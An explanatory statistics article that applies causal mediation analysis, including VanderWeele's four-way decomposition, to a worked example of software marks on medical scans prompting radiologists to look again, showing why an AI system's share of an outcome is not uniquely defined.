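# When an AI's effect depends on the human response: why the outcome has no unique AI share

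## AI output, human response and outcome: the notation and an example

Many AI systems have their effect through the people who read their output. For example, software marks a region on a medical scan, the mark prompts a radiologist to look at that region again, and the radiologist finds a tumour. Suppose the radiologist would have missed the tumour after only glancing at the marked region, or after looking at the scan a second time without the mark. How much of the finding is due to the software?

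Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces an effect through something in between, can break down the software's effect, but it doesn't give the software a single percentage unless the analyst adds a convention. One could argue for half, because the mark and the radiologist's second look were both necessary, or for all of it, because the radiologist would not have looked again without the mark. Researchers have mostly used this kind of analysis in health and social science, to study drugs, diets and training programmes. In the scan example, the AI system's output takes the place of the drug.

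### Potential outcomes

Three variables describe the case, and each is either 1 or 0. The AI output, A, is 1 if the radiologist sees a mark. The human response, M, is 1 if the radiologist looks a second time. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the radiologist finds the tumour.

The analysis assumes that the intervention comes before the mediator, here M, and the mediator before the outcome, as Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal mediation analysis*. So M covers only what the radiologist does after the mark appears, or would have appeared, and before the verdict on the scan. M also has to mean the same thing with and without a mark, a condition that Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) state in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*. "Looked again" meets this condition, but "accepted the software's suggestion" does not, because an unmarked scan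 carries no suggestion to accept.

A potential outcome is what would happen in a particular case under a particular condition. Each scan has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if the radiologist reads the scan with the mark, and Y(0) is the result if the same radiologist reads it without the mark, with everything else unchanged. Only one of the two occurs, because a radiologist who has seen the mark can't then read the scan as if they hadn't. The second look also has two potential values. M(1) is 1 if the radiologist would look again at the scan with the mark, and M(0) is 1 if they would look again without it.

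Y(a, m) stands for the result if someone fixed both the mark and the second look. For instance, Y(0, 1) is the result with no mark on the screen and a hospital rule that requires the radiologist to look twice. If someone fixes only the mark and the radiologist responds naturally, M takes the value M(a), so Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)). Statisticians call this the composition assumption, and it adds little to the definitions.

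The notation also permits combinations that nobody can observe. Y(1, M(0)) is the result on a marked scan if the radiologist looked again only where they would have without the mark. If the mark changes the radiologist's behaviour, no actual reading of the scan corresponds to this combination. The symbol is still useful because definitions of direct and indirect effects depend on it.

Fixing M requires assumptions that the notation does not show. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, require reasonable agreement about what intervention would set a variable to its value. They also state an assumption called consistency, which means that a treatment has the same effect on a person whether the person chose it or someone imposed it, and regardless of what treatment other people receive. Both parts of this assumption could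 fail in a radiology department. A radiologist may take a more cursory second look when a rule requires it than when the decision is their own. And a radiologist who has dismissed forty false marks in a morning may treat the next one differently, in which case the marks on other scans affect the reading of this one. In the scan example, both parts hold by stipulation.

### The total effect in the scan example

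For a single scan the total effect of the mark is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the radiologist finds the tumour only with the mark, 0 if the mark makes no difference, and −1 if the mark leads the radiologist to miss a tumour they would otherwise have found. Since nobody observes both potential outcomes, the effect on a single scan stays unknown, and researchers estimate an average instead:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

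E stands for the average over all scans. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the effect is a difference between two probabilities. A trial could estimate it by showing marks on a random half of the scans and comparing the detection rates of the two halves by subtraction.

An average effect like this can be positive even when some people are harmed. Nguyen and colleagues give a toy example of eight students and a college preparation programme, with readiness for college scored from 0 to 10. The programme raises readiness by 1.625 points on average but leaves two students worse off.

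The scan example uses invented rates. Every scan in it contains a tumour, so false alarms do not enter.

| | Chance of finding the tumour, no second look | Chance of finding the tumour, second look | How often a second look happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 0.10 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Mark | 0.15 | 0.80 | 70% |

For the table, we also assume that whether a scan gets a second look is unrelated to how easily its tumour shows. If radiologists went back mainly to scans that already looked suspicious, the figure of 0.80, an average over all scans, would be too low for the scans that get a second look, and the calculations below would be wrong.

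Of the unmarked scans, 80% get no second look, and the chance of finding the tumour in these is 0.10. The other 20% get a second look, and the chance is 0.25.

E[Y(0)] = 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13

With the mark, 30% of scans get no second look and 70% do.

E[Y(1)] = 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.045 + 0.56 = 0.605

TE = 0.605 − 0.13 = 0.475

So out of 1,000 scans with a tumour, radiologists find 605 with the marks and 130 without them. The difference of 475 is the number of tumours they find because of the marks, minus any they miss because of them.

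This total effect depends partly on the radiologists' habits. Suppose the same software were used at a busier hospital, where marks prompted a second look only 30% of the time and nothing else in the table changed. The detection rate with marks would be 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.345, and the total effect would fall to 0.215, less than half its earlier value. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a similar example in which a drug causes headaches in some patients, who take aspirin that may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The total effect measures how much the drug helps given how people currently use aspirin, and it could change if they used it differently.

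### Mediators and moderators

The second look is a mediator, a variable that the AI output changes and that changes the outcome. The mark raises the frequency of second looks from 20% to 70%, and a second look at a marked scan raises the chance of finding the tumour from 15% to 80%.

The radiologist's skill, by contrast, is a moderator, a variable that the AI output does not change but that alters the size of its effect. A mark on one scan does not make the radiologist more or less skilled, but a radiologist who finds nearly every tumour unaided has little to gain from the mark. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) uses diet and sex to illustrate the contrast. Diet may carry part of the effect of social and economic status on heart disease, while sex moderates the effect of a medicine that lowers blood pressure more in women than in men.

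The same variable can be a mediator in one study and a moderator in another. Social support is a moderator when it weakens the link between depressive symptoms and suicidality, but a mediator when a community programme tries to reduce loneliness by increasing support. Radiologists' skill could likewise be a mediator in a study of years of work with the software, which might train them or let their skill decline. Statistical analysis generally cannot settle which role a variable has, so the researcher has to decide beforehand from knowledge of the case.

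Schuler and colleagues report that some methodologists require a moderator to precede the cause whose effect it alters, while others hold that it need not precede the cause or be independent of it. Under the looser definition, the second look would count as a moderator as well as a mediator, because the mark helps far more when the radiologist looks again. Under the narrower one, the second look is only a mediator, and the way it combines with the mark is called an interaction.

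### Additive interaction

With neither mark nor second look the chance of finding the tumour is 0.10. The mark alone adds 0.05 to that, and the second look alone adds 0.15. If the two effects simply added up, the pair would add 0.20 and bring the chance to 0.30. It is in fact 0.80. The missing 0.50 is the additive interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

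E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 1)] + E[Y(0, 0)] = 0.80 − 0.15 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.50

Statisticians use the same formula for trials that test two treatments at once, as in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*. A result of zero means there is no additive interaction, and a negative result means the combined effect of the pair is less than the sum of their separate effects.

Two other calculations give the same 0.50. The mark adds 0.05 without a second look and 0.55 with one, a difference of 0.50. The second look adds 0.15 on an unmarked scan and 0.65 on a marked one, again a difference of 0.50. The formula is symmetric in the two causes, so it does not assign the 0.50 to the mark rather than to the second look.

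The word "additive" is necessary because an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another, as VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, pointed out in 2009. In the scan example, the mark alone multiplies the chance of finding the tumour by 1.5, and the second look alone multiplies it by 2.5. If the chance with both had been 0.375 (0.10 × 1.5 × 2.5), an analyst working with ratios would have reported no interaction, while an analyst working with differences would have reported an interaction of 0.075. With the actual figure of 0.80, both would find an interaction, though they would express its size differently.

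Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, distinguish effect modification from interaction, which people often confuse. Effect modification is how the effect of a single intervention varies across groups. A hospital that switched the marks on and off and compared its junior and senior radiologists would be measuring effect modification. They reserve "interaction" for what happens when someone intervenes on two causes. To measure the 0.50 directly, the hospital would have to control the second looks as well as the marks.

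### The "both needed" case

The opening puzzle is starker than the table. In it the radiologist finds the tumour only with a mark and a second look together, and looks again only after a mark. In symbols:

Y(1, 1) = 1, and Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) = Y(0, 0) = 0

M(1) = 1, and M(0) = 0

With the mark, the radiologist looks again and finds the tumour, so Y(1) = Y(1, 1) = 1. Without the mark, the radiologist doesn't look again and misses the tumour, so Y(0) = Y(0, 0) = 0. The total effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and the additive interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Neither the mark nor the second look has an effect without the other, but the mark causes the second look.

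The same pattern occurs outside AI. Pearl describes a treatment that helps a patient only in the presence of aspirin, which the patient takes if and only if a doctor gives the treatment. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) describes a case in clownfish. All clownfish begin life male, and in each group one adult male turns into a female, who then needs a male to fertilise her eggs. Asking what fraction of the offspring is due to the males is like asking what fraction of the outcome is due to the software.

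### Direct and indirect effects

One way to approach the question is to split the total effect into a direct effect, which does not pass through the second look, and an indirect effect, which does. For decades, social scientists calculated the indirect effect by multiplying two regression coefficients, one for the effect of the cause on the mediator and one for the effect of the mediator on the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues list the conditions under which that product matches a causal effect in the simplest, linear case. One condition is that the cause and the mediator do not interact, and the scan example violates it with an interaction of 0.50.

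Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and Pearl instead defined the two effects counterfactually, as contrasts between potential outcomes, including ones like Y(1, M(0)). On their approach, the direct effect of the mark is the effect it would have had if something had prevented it from changing the second look. This definition makes sense with or without interaction, but measuring the effects is harder. Robins and Greenland showed that when the cause and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomises both the cause and a means of blocking the mediator's effect cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Pearl later gave conditions under which the averages of both can be estimated from data, including an assumption about how potential responses under one condition relate to potential outcomes under another.

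## Four components of an AI system's effect

Splitting an effect into a direct and an indirect effect means including the additive interaction in one of the two. In 2014 VanderWeele published a split into four components, two of which consist of interaction.

### Deriving the components

For a single scan, a second look without a mark adds B = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). With a mark, a second look adds Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which equals B + I, where I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) is the additive interaction.

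Since M is either 0 or 1, the result of each reading is the result without a second look, plus whatever the second look adds if it happens:

Y(0) = Y(0, 0) + B × M(0)

Y(1) = Y(1, 0) + (B + I) × M(1)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + B × [M(1) − M(0)] + I × M(1)

The term I × M(1) lumps together second looks that would have happened anyway and second looks that the mark prompted. Since M(1) = M(0) + [M(1) − M(0)], it splits into I × M(0) and I × [M(1) − M(0)]. The result is VanderWeele's identity:

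Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + I × M(0) + I × [M(1) − M(0)] + B × [M(1) − M(0)]

or, with a name for each term in the same order,

TE = CDE + INTref + INTmed + PIE

The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the effect of the mark when the radiologist does not look again, with or without the mark. It is non-zero if the mark changes what the radiologist finds in a single look.

The reference interaction (INTref) is non-zero if the radiologist would have looked again even without the mark and the mark changes the effect of that second look.

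The mediated interaction (INTmed) also requires the mark and the second look to interact, but it occurs only if the mark changes whether the radiologist looks again.

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is non-zero if the mark changes whether the radiologist looks again, and a second look would change the result even on an unmarked scan.

This decomposition is algebraic, so it holds for every scan without any assumption about confounding. How the effect splits into components depends on fixing the second look at "never" in the CDE. Fixing it at "always" would change the CDE and the reference interaction.

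### The components in the scan example

In the scan example the average of each component is a product of averages from the table of detection rates.

| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | 0.15 − 0.10 | 0.05 |
| INTref | 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.10 |
| INTmed | 0.50 × (0.70 − 0.20) | 0.25 |
| PIE | (0.25 − 0.10) × (0.70 − 0.20) | 0.075 |
| Total effect | | 0.475 |

Suppose a mark never makes a radiologist skip a second look they would otherwise take. Then 1,000 scans fall into three groups: 300 get no second look with or without a mark, 200 get one either way, and 500 get one only if marked.

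- In the 300, the mark raises the chance of finding the tumour from 0.10 to 0.15. That is 15 more tumours, all of them from the CDE.
- In the 200, the mark raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.80, which is 110 more tumours. The CDE accounts for 10 and the reference interaction for 100.
- In the 500, the mark brings the second look with it, and the chance goes from 0.10 to 0.80. That is 350 more tumours: 25 from the CDE, 75 from the pure indirect effect and 250 from the mediated interaction.

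The three groups together account for the 475 extra tumours. Just over half come from the mediated interaction, where radiologists went back because of the mark and also needed the mark for going back to help.

With real data, an analyst would usually fit two regressions, one for the outcome and one for the mediator. For the scan example they are

E[Y] = 0.10 + 0.05A + 0.15M + 0.50AM

E[M] = 0.20 + 0.50A

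The CDE is the coefficient of A in the outcome regression, 0.05. The reference interaction is 0.50 × 0.20, the mediated interaction 0.50 × 0.50, and the pure indirect effect 0.15 × 0.50. The pure indirect effect has the same form as the old product-of-coefficients estimate. But the old method leaves out the AM term, so it has no counterpart to the two interaction components.

### The "both needed" case

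In the "both needed" case, the additive interaction is 1, M(0) is 0 and M(1) is 1. Neither the mark nor the second look changes the outcome alone, so the CDE and the pure indirect effect are both 0. The reference interaction is 1 × 0 = 0, because the radiologist would not have looked again without the mark. The mediated interaction is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, which is the entire effect.

This case is easy to confuse with pure mediation, in which the whole effect also runs through the second look. Ikram and VanderWeele distinguish the two with medical examples. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account it heals if the reflux stops. The effect is a mediated interaction because the reflux has to persist for the inflammation to cause cancer. A high dose of radiation damages the gonads permanently, and its effect on fertility is pure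 mediation because the damage causes infertility long after the exposure has ended.

For the scan, the corresponding test is whether the radiologist still needs the mark during the second look. If the software erased its mark when the radiologist turned back to the scan, a purely mediated effect would remain, but a mediated interaction would disappear. Ikram and VanderWeele expect the two to occur together in many real diseases. The scan example also has both, with 0.25 of mediated interaction and 0.075 of pure mediation.

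### Combining the components

Most of the quantities that researchers report in studies of mediation and interaction are sums of these components.

| Composite effect | Sum | Scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | CDE + INTref | 0.15 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | CDE + INTref + INTmed | 0.40 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | PIE + INTmed | 0.325 |
| Portion eliminated | INTref + INTmed + PIE | 0.425 |
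| Portion attributable to interaction | INTref + INTmed | 0.35 |

The pure direct effect is the direct effect as Robins and Greenland, and also Pearl, defined it. It is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is 0.28 − 0.13 = 0.15. The total indirect effect is the rest of the difference, 0.605 − 0.28 = 0.325.

These two add up to the total effect, and so do the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two splits agree when there is no additive interaction and generally differ when there is, so the percentage attributed to the second look can be quite different under each. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, had already avoided the choice by keeping the mediated interaction as a separate term, which gives 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.25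 here.

The splits differ only in where they put the mediated interaction. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, write it in a form that shows why either place is possible:

INTmed = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))

In the scan example, the averages give 0.605 − 0.205 − 0.28 + 0.13 = 0.25. Grouping the terms by whether there is a mark gives (0.605 − 0.28) − (0.205 − 0.13) = 0.325 − 0.075, so 0.25 is how much more the extra second looks achieve with the mark than without it. Grouping them by how often radiologists look again gives (0.605 − 0.205) − (0.28 − 0.13) = 0.40 − 0.15, so 0.25 is also how much more the mark achieves when radiologists look again as often as they do with marks than when they do so as often as without marks. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) treats these readings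 as equivalent, with the same quantity measuring how far the indirect effect depends on the treatment and how far the direct effect depends on the mediator.

VanderWeele still usually counts the mediated interaction as part of the indirect effect, because it is zero unless the exposure changes the mediator, so someone who asks how much of an effect is mediated would arguably want it included. He also allows that the pure indirect effect may be more useful in some contexts. Most software follows the same convention, as does *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), on survey experiments in which respondents judge profiles with randomly varied features. The convention suits questions about mediation, but the 0.25 still depends just as much on the mark being there during the second look.

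An analyst who takes the pure direct effect from one split and the pure indirect effect from the other leaves out the mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, yet the drug works. Its whole effect is the mediated interaction, as in the "both needed" scan.

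The portion eliminated is the total effect minus the CDE. If a hospital banned second looks, the effect of the marks would fall from 0.475 to 0.05, so the ban would eliminate 0.425. VanderWeele's identity shows that this difference is the part of the effect due to mediation, to interaction or to both. The difference therefore has a meaningful causal interpretation even when the exposure and the mediator interact, although *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* holds that it does not. Not all of the 0.425 is mediated, because 0.10 of it is reference interaction, which comes from second looks that the mark did not cause.

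The number of components grows quickly if the AI output changes more than one thing that people do. A mark might prompt a radiologist both to look again and to ask a colleague. With two mediators like these, Gao and colleagues divide the effect into ten components, including one for the interaction between the two mediators and another for the interaction of both mediators with the AI output.

### A genetic variant, smoking and lung cancer

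VanderWeele tried the decomposition on a problem from genetic epidemiology. Researchers knew a variant on chromosome 15 was associated with both smoking and lung cancer, but disagreed about whether it caused cancer directly or by making people smoke more. VanderWeele used data from a case-control study at Massachusetts General Hospital on 1,836 people with lung cancer and 1,452 without it. He compared people who had two copies of the risk version with people who had none. The mediator was the number of cigarettes smoked per day. He adjusted for sex, age, education and how long people had smoked.

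In this study, people with two copies had 1.77 times the risk of people with none (the risk ratio). VanderWeele split the excess relative risk, which is the risk ratio minus 1. Moving to this scale divides every component by the same number, so their percentages stay the same.

| Component | Excess relative risk | 95% interval | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE (no smoking) | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.79 | 39% |
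| INTref | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.73 | 55% |
| INTmed | 0.034 | −0.02 to 0.09 | 4% |
| PIE | 0.014 | −0.01 to 0.04 | 2% |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.33 to 1.21 | 100% |

The pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction add up to the percentage mediated by smoking, 6% (−3% to 15%). The two interactions add up to the percentage due to interaction with smoking, 59% (9% to 109%). These figures overlap because both include the mediated interaction.

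The 6% correctly indicates that the variant did little of its harm by making people smoke more. But according to the estimates, more than half of the excess risk arose because the variant was more dangerous to people who smoked, and most of their smoking had nothing to do with the variant. A reader given only the 6% could easily have concluded that smoking hardly mattered.

The intervals are wide, and only the interval for the reference interaction excludes zero. The estimate of 0.30 for people who do not smoke looks especially unreliable, because large meta-analyses had found no association between the variant and lung cancer among people who had never smoked. VanderWeele also notes that cigarettes per day may not capture relevant aspects of smoking, such as how deeply people inhale.

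Interaction is also important in the scan example, where it accounts for 0.35 of the 0.475. But most of it is mediated there, because marks change how often radiologists look again far more than the variant changes how much people smoke.

### When percentages make sense

VanderWeele warns that percentages like these generally make sense only if all the components have the same sign. They also become very unstable when the total effect is close to zero, as can happen when positive and negative components nearly cancel.

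In a variant of the "both needed" case, either the mark or the second look would have been enough to find the tumour, and the radiologist looks again only after a mark. The CDE and the pure indirect effect are then both 1. The additive interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the mediated interaction is −1 and the total effect is 1. As percentages of the total effect, the components are 100%, 100% and −100%. They add up to 100%, but none of them is a share in the ordinary sense.

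The problem also comes up in real trials. In *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a trial that assigned 130 people with Parkinson's disease to six months of aerobic or non-aerobic exercise, with complete data for 114. Aerobic exercise lowered the motor symptom score by 3.8 points (lower is better). With physical fitness as the mediator, the CDE was −2.7 points, the pure indirect effect −0.8, the mediated interaction −0.4 and the reference interaction +0.2.

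The reference interaction went in the opposite direction, so it was −6% of the benefit. Hilkens and colleagues give the percentages as an illustration and say that one should generally not calculate them when a component goes the opposite way. There were also too few data to split the benefit precisely. The estimated percentage mediated was 34%, with an interval from −44% to 63%.

### The four no-confounding assumptions

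VanderWeele lists four assumptions under which researchers can estimate the average of each component. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of". Each assumption must hold among cases that are alike on the measured variables, such as the radiologist's experience.

| Assumption | Symbols | Components that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unmeasured affects both the mark and the outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ A | All four |
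| Nothing unmeasured affects both the second look and the outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ M, given A | All four |
| Nothing unmeasured affects both the mark and the second look | M(a) ⊥ A | INTref, INTmed, PIE |
| Cross-world independence | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′), where a and a′ differ | INTref, INTmed, PIE |

Showing marks on a random half of the scans removes confounding between the mark and the outcome and between the mark and the second look. It does not remove confounding between the second look and the outcome because, as Hilkens and colleagues stress, a trial randomises the exposure but leaves the mediator to the participants. The scan example assumes that there is no such confounding. Hilkens and colleagues had to make the same assumption for the exercise trial, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong.

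Nabi and Benkeser add a requirement called positivity, which means that every combination of exposure and mediator has some chance of occurring. The "both needed" case violates it. Radiologists look twice at every marked scan and never look twice at an unmarked one, so the hospital's records contain only marked scans where a second look was taken and the tumour was found, and unmarked scans where no second look was taken and the tumour was missed. The records would be identical if the mark alone were enough, if the second look alone were enough, or if either one were enough. To find out which of these is true, someone would have to make radiologists look twice at unmarked scans and stop them from looking twice at marked ones.

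The CDE is the easiest component to estimate because it needs only the first two assumptions in the table. Those two are also enough to estimate the portion eliminated, which is the total effect minus the CDE. So a hospital could learn that 0.425 of the marks' effect depends on second looks in some way without being able to tell how it divides into 0.10, 0.25 and 0.075. If every assumption except cross-world independence holds, these three numbers have only a weaker meaning, in which random draws replace each radiologist's own response.

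### Cross-world independence

Cross-world independence is the assumption that what a person would do under one condition is unrelated to the outcome that person would have under the other. In the scan example, whether a radiologist would look again at the unmarked scan must be unrelated to whether they would find the tumour on the marked scan after a second look.

The assumption matters because the reference interaction is the average of a product, I × M(0). The interaction I contains Y(1, 1), which comes from the reading with a mark, while M(0) comes from the reading without one. Multiplying the two averages, 0.50 × 0.20, gives the average of the product only if the two quantities are uncorrelated.

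Suppose instead that the radiologists who take a second look unprompted also benefit most from a mark. In the 200 scans per 1,000 that get a second look with or without a mark, radiologists find every tumour when there is a mark. In the 500 that get a second look only because of the mark, they find 72%. That makes 200 + 360 = 560 tumours in 700 scans, which is still 80%. In the remaining 300, radiologists would find 80% if someone marked the scan and made them look twice.

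Every number in the original table stays the same, and researchers running a trial that controlled both marks and second looks would find the same four detection rates. But the reference interaction is now 0.14 (0.70 × 0.20) instead of 0.10, and the mediated interaction is 0.21 (0.42 × 0.50) instead of 0.25.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore calls the assumption stronger than the other three, since no physical experiment can ensure it. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) likewise reports that critics object to it mainly because no experiment can verify it. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) notes that Robins and Greenland thought only a crossover trial without carryover could check it. The same radiologist would have to read the same scan under both conditions, and everything, including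 the radiologist's memory, would have to be restored between readings to how it was before the first.

Whether to accept cross-world independence depends partly on the researcher's causal model. In Pearl's model, each variable has its own source of random variation, independent of all the others, which implies cross-world independence. Robins's model does not imply it, because that model includes assumptions only about what happens within a single condition. Nabi and Benkeser call cross-world independence the most controversial of the standard assumptions.

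Researchers often take this assumption to mean that the exposure must not affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For instance, a mark might make a radiologist more alert, which might make them more likely both to look again and to spot the tumour. That would violate the assumption even if the hospital had measured alertness.

Andrews and Didelez show that ruling out such variables is not enough. They imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by letting people walk faster. A gene slows walking in people who keep their natural knees, but not in people with artificial ones. It also causes bad scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. The gene doesn't confound the relationship between walking speed and quality of life within either group, but it links how fast a person would walk without surgery to what the same person's quality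 of life would be after it.

Robins and Greenland showed that one can estimate direct and indirect effects without assuming cross-world independence if no individual has any additive interaction between the exposure and the mediator. Assuming no interaction doesn't help with the scan example, because it would set the reference and mediated interactions to zero, and in the "both needed" case the mediated interaction is the whole effect.

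One can also calculate bounds instead of a single number. Andrews and Didelez reproduce a formula from Robins and Richardson for the case where all three variables are binary. With the rates in the scan example, it puts the pure direct effect between −0.13 and 0.22, and so the total indirect effect between 0.255 and 0.605. Assuming cross-world independence would give a pure direct effect of exactly 0.15. Nabi and Benkeser caution that such bounds can be wider than necessary. Still, one cannot tell from the detection rates alone whether the pure direct effect is positive.

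The error from wrongly assuming cross-world independence may be much smaller than such bounds suggest. Andrews and Didelez calculated it for 327,680 combinations of values based on the knee example. For a yes-or-no outcome and values they considered plausible, the estimated direct effect was off by at most about 0.04. That can still be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the standard formula gave −0.017, while the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566.

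## Which human variable interacts with the AI output

The components so far describe how the mark interacts with a second look. But "human judgment" could also mean the radiologist's final decision about the patient, or the skill the radiologist brought to the scan. Each meaning gives a different decomposition of the same event.

### Three codings of one event

A skilled radiologist reads a scan with a mark on it. The mark prompts a second look, the radiologist recognises a tumour and calls the patient back, and a biopsy confirms it. Without the mark, the radiologist would have glanced at the scan once and sent the patient home. A less skilled colleague would have sent the patient home either way.

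To keep the decision separate from the outcome, we count a tumour as found (Y = 1) once a biopsy confirms it, and we assume this happens whenever a radiologist calls the patient back. The total effect is 1 − 0 = 1, whatever M stands for.

**If M is the second look**, we have the "both needed" case again. The additive interaction is 1, and the mediated interaction is the entire effect.

**M is the final decision**, which equals 1 if the radiologist calls the patient back. The biopsy result depends on whether the patient comes back, not on what was on the radiologist's screen, so Y(a, m) = Y(m). Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 1) are therefore both 1, and Y(1, 0) and Y(0, 0) are both 0. The additive interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, so both interaction components are 0. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is 0 − 0 = 0, and the pure indirect effect is (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 1.

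**M is skill**, and it equals 1 if the radiologist is skilled. Only a skilled radiologist with a mark finds the tumour, so the additive interaction is 1, as it was for the second look. But the mark doesn't change the radiologist's skill, so for a skilled radiologist M(0) and M(1) are both 1. The reference interaction is 1 × 1 = 1, the mediated interaction is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the CDE and the pure indirect effect are also 0.

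An analyst could therefore truthfully report that the effect is entirely mediated interaction, entirely mediation without interaction, or not mediated at all.

The scan example gives a less extreme version of the same result, though extending it to skill requires one more assumption. Suppose skilled radiologists read half the scans, and the mark raises their detection rate from 0.145 to 0.745 and their less skilled colleagues' rate from 0.115 to 0.465. The average rates are still 0.13 without the mark and 0.605 with it. The mark adds 0.60 for the skilled and 0.35 for the less skilled, so the additive interaction is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 and the reference interaction is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

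| What M stands for | CDE | INTref | INTmed | PIE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Final decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Skill | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

The last row depends on a causal claim about skill. Hilkens and colleagues point out that the four-way decomposition does not quantify effect modification, because calling a variable an effect modifier does not assume that it causes the outcome. To call the 0.125 a reference interaction, an analyst must assume that skilled radiologists with less training would have done as badly as the less skilled ones. If the skilled radiologists also have better screens, some of the 0.125 may be due to the screens.

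### When the whole effect passes through the decision

Research on AI advice often uses the final decision as the mediator. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) assumes that advice to a clinician affects the patient only through the clinician's decision. That assumption implies that 100% of the effect passes through the human, so the figure is not a discovery about how the clinician and the software work together.

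It is also compatible with a strong interaction inside the decision. In the event above, the radiologist calls the patient back only if there is a mark and the radiologist is skilled. If the decision is the outcome, the additive interaction between mark and skill is 1. If the decision is M instead, that interaction is contained in M(1) − M(0), the effect of the mark on the decision, which the decomposition does not split. An analyst can recover the interaction by decomposing this effect separately, with the second look or skill as the mediator.

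According to *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), the assumption fails when a recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision, or when a yes-or-no variable leaves out aspects of the action, such as effort or timing. For instance, a mark might help the radiologist tell the surgeon where to put the needle. If biopsies then confirmed every tumour after a marked scan but only 80% after an unmarked one, Y(0, 1) would average 0.80 instead of 1. For the radiologist who calls the patient back only after a mark, the effect would split into a pure indirect effect of 0.80 and a mediated interaction of 0.20.

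*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies a risk score that judges see before deciding on bail. The assumption that the score affects the outcome only through the judge's decision would fail if a judge told an arrestee about the score and this changed the arrestee's behaviour. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses a more general notation that allows the outcome to depend on both the decision and the recommendation.

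### Skill after a year of marks

Skill is fixed during a single reading, but the AI's marks on earlier scans may have changed it. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects for people who use an algorithm repeatedly. The global effect compares people who have always had its help with people who never have. The immediate effect compares people getting help for the first time with people who have never had it. The habituation effect compares people who have always had help with people getting it for the first time. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it.

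Suppose a year of using the marks lowers the proportion of scans read by skilled radiologists from 50% to 40% and changes nothing else. The detection rate with marks falls to 0.40 × 0.745 + 0.60 × 0.465 = 0.577. If the hospital then switches the marks off, the rate is 0.40 × 0.145 + 0.60 × 0.115 = 0.127.

| Effect after a year | Calculation | Value | Equivalent with skill as M |
|---|---|---|---|
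| Global | 0.577 − 0.13 | 0.447 | Total effect |
| Immediate | 0.605 − 0.13 | 0.475 | Pure direct effect |
| Habituation | 0.577 − 0.605 | −0.028 | Total indirect effect |
| Skilling | 0.127 − 0.13 | −0.003 | Pure indirect effect |

The mediated interaction, the habituation effect minus the skilling effect, is −0.025. So most of the harm from lost skill comes from making worse use of the marks, and very little from reading worse without them.

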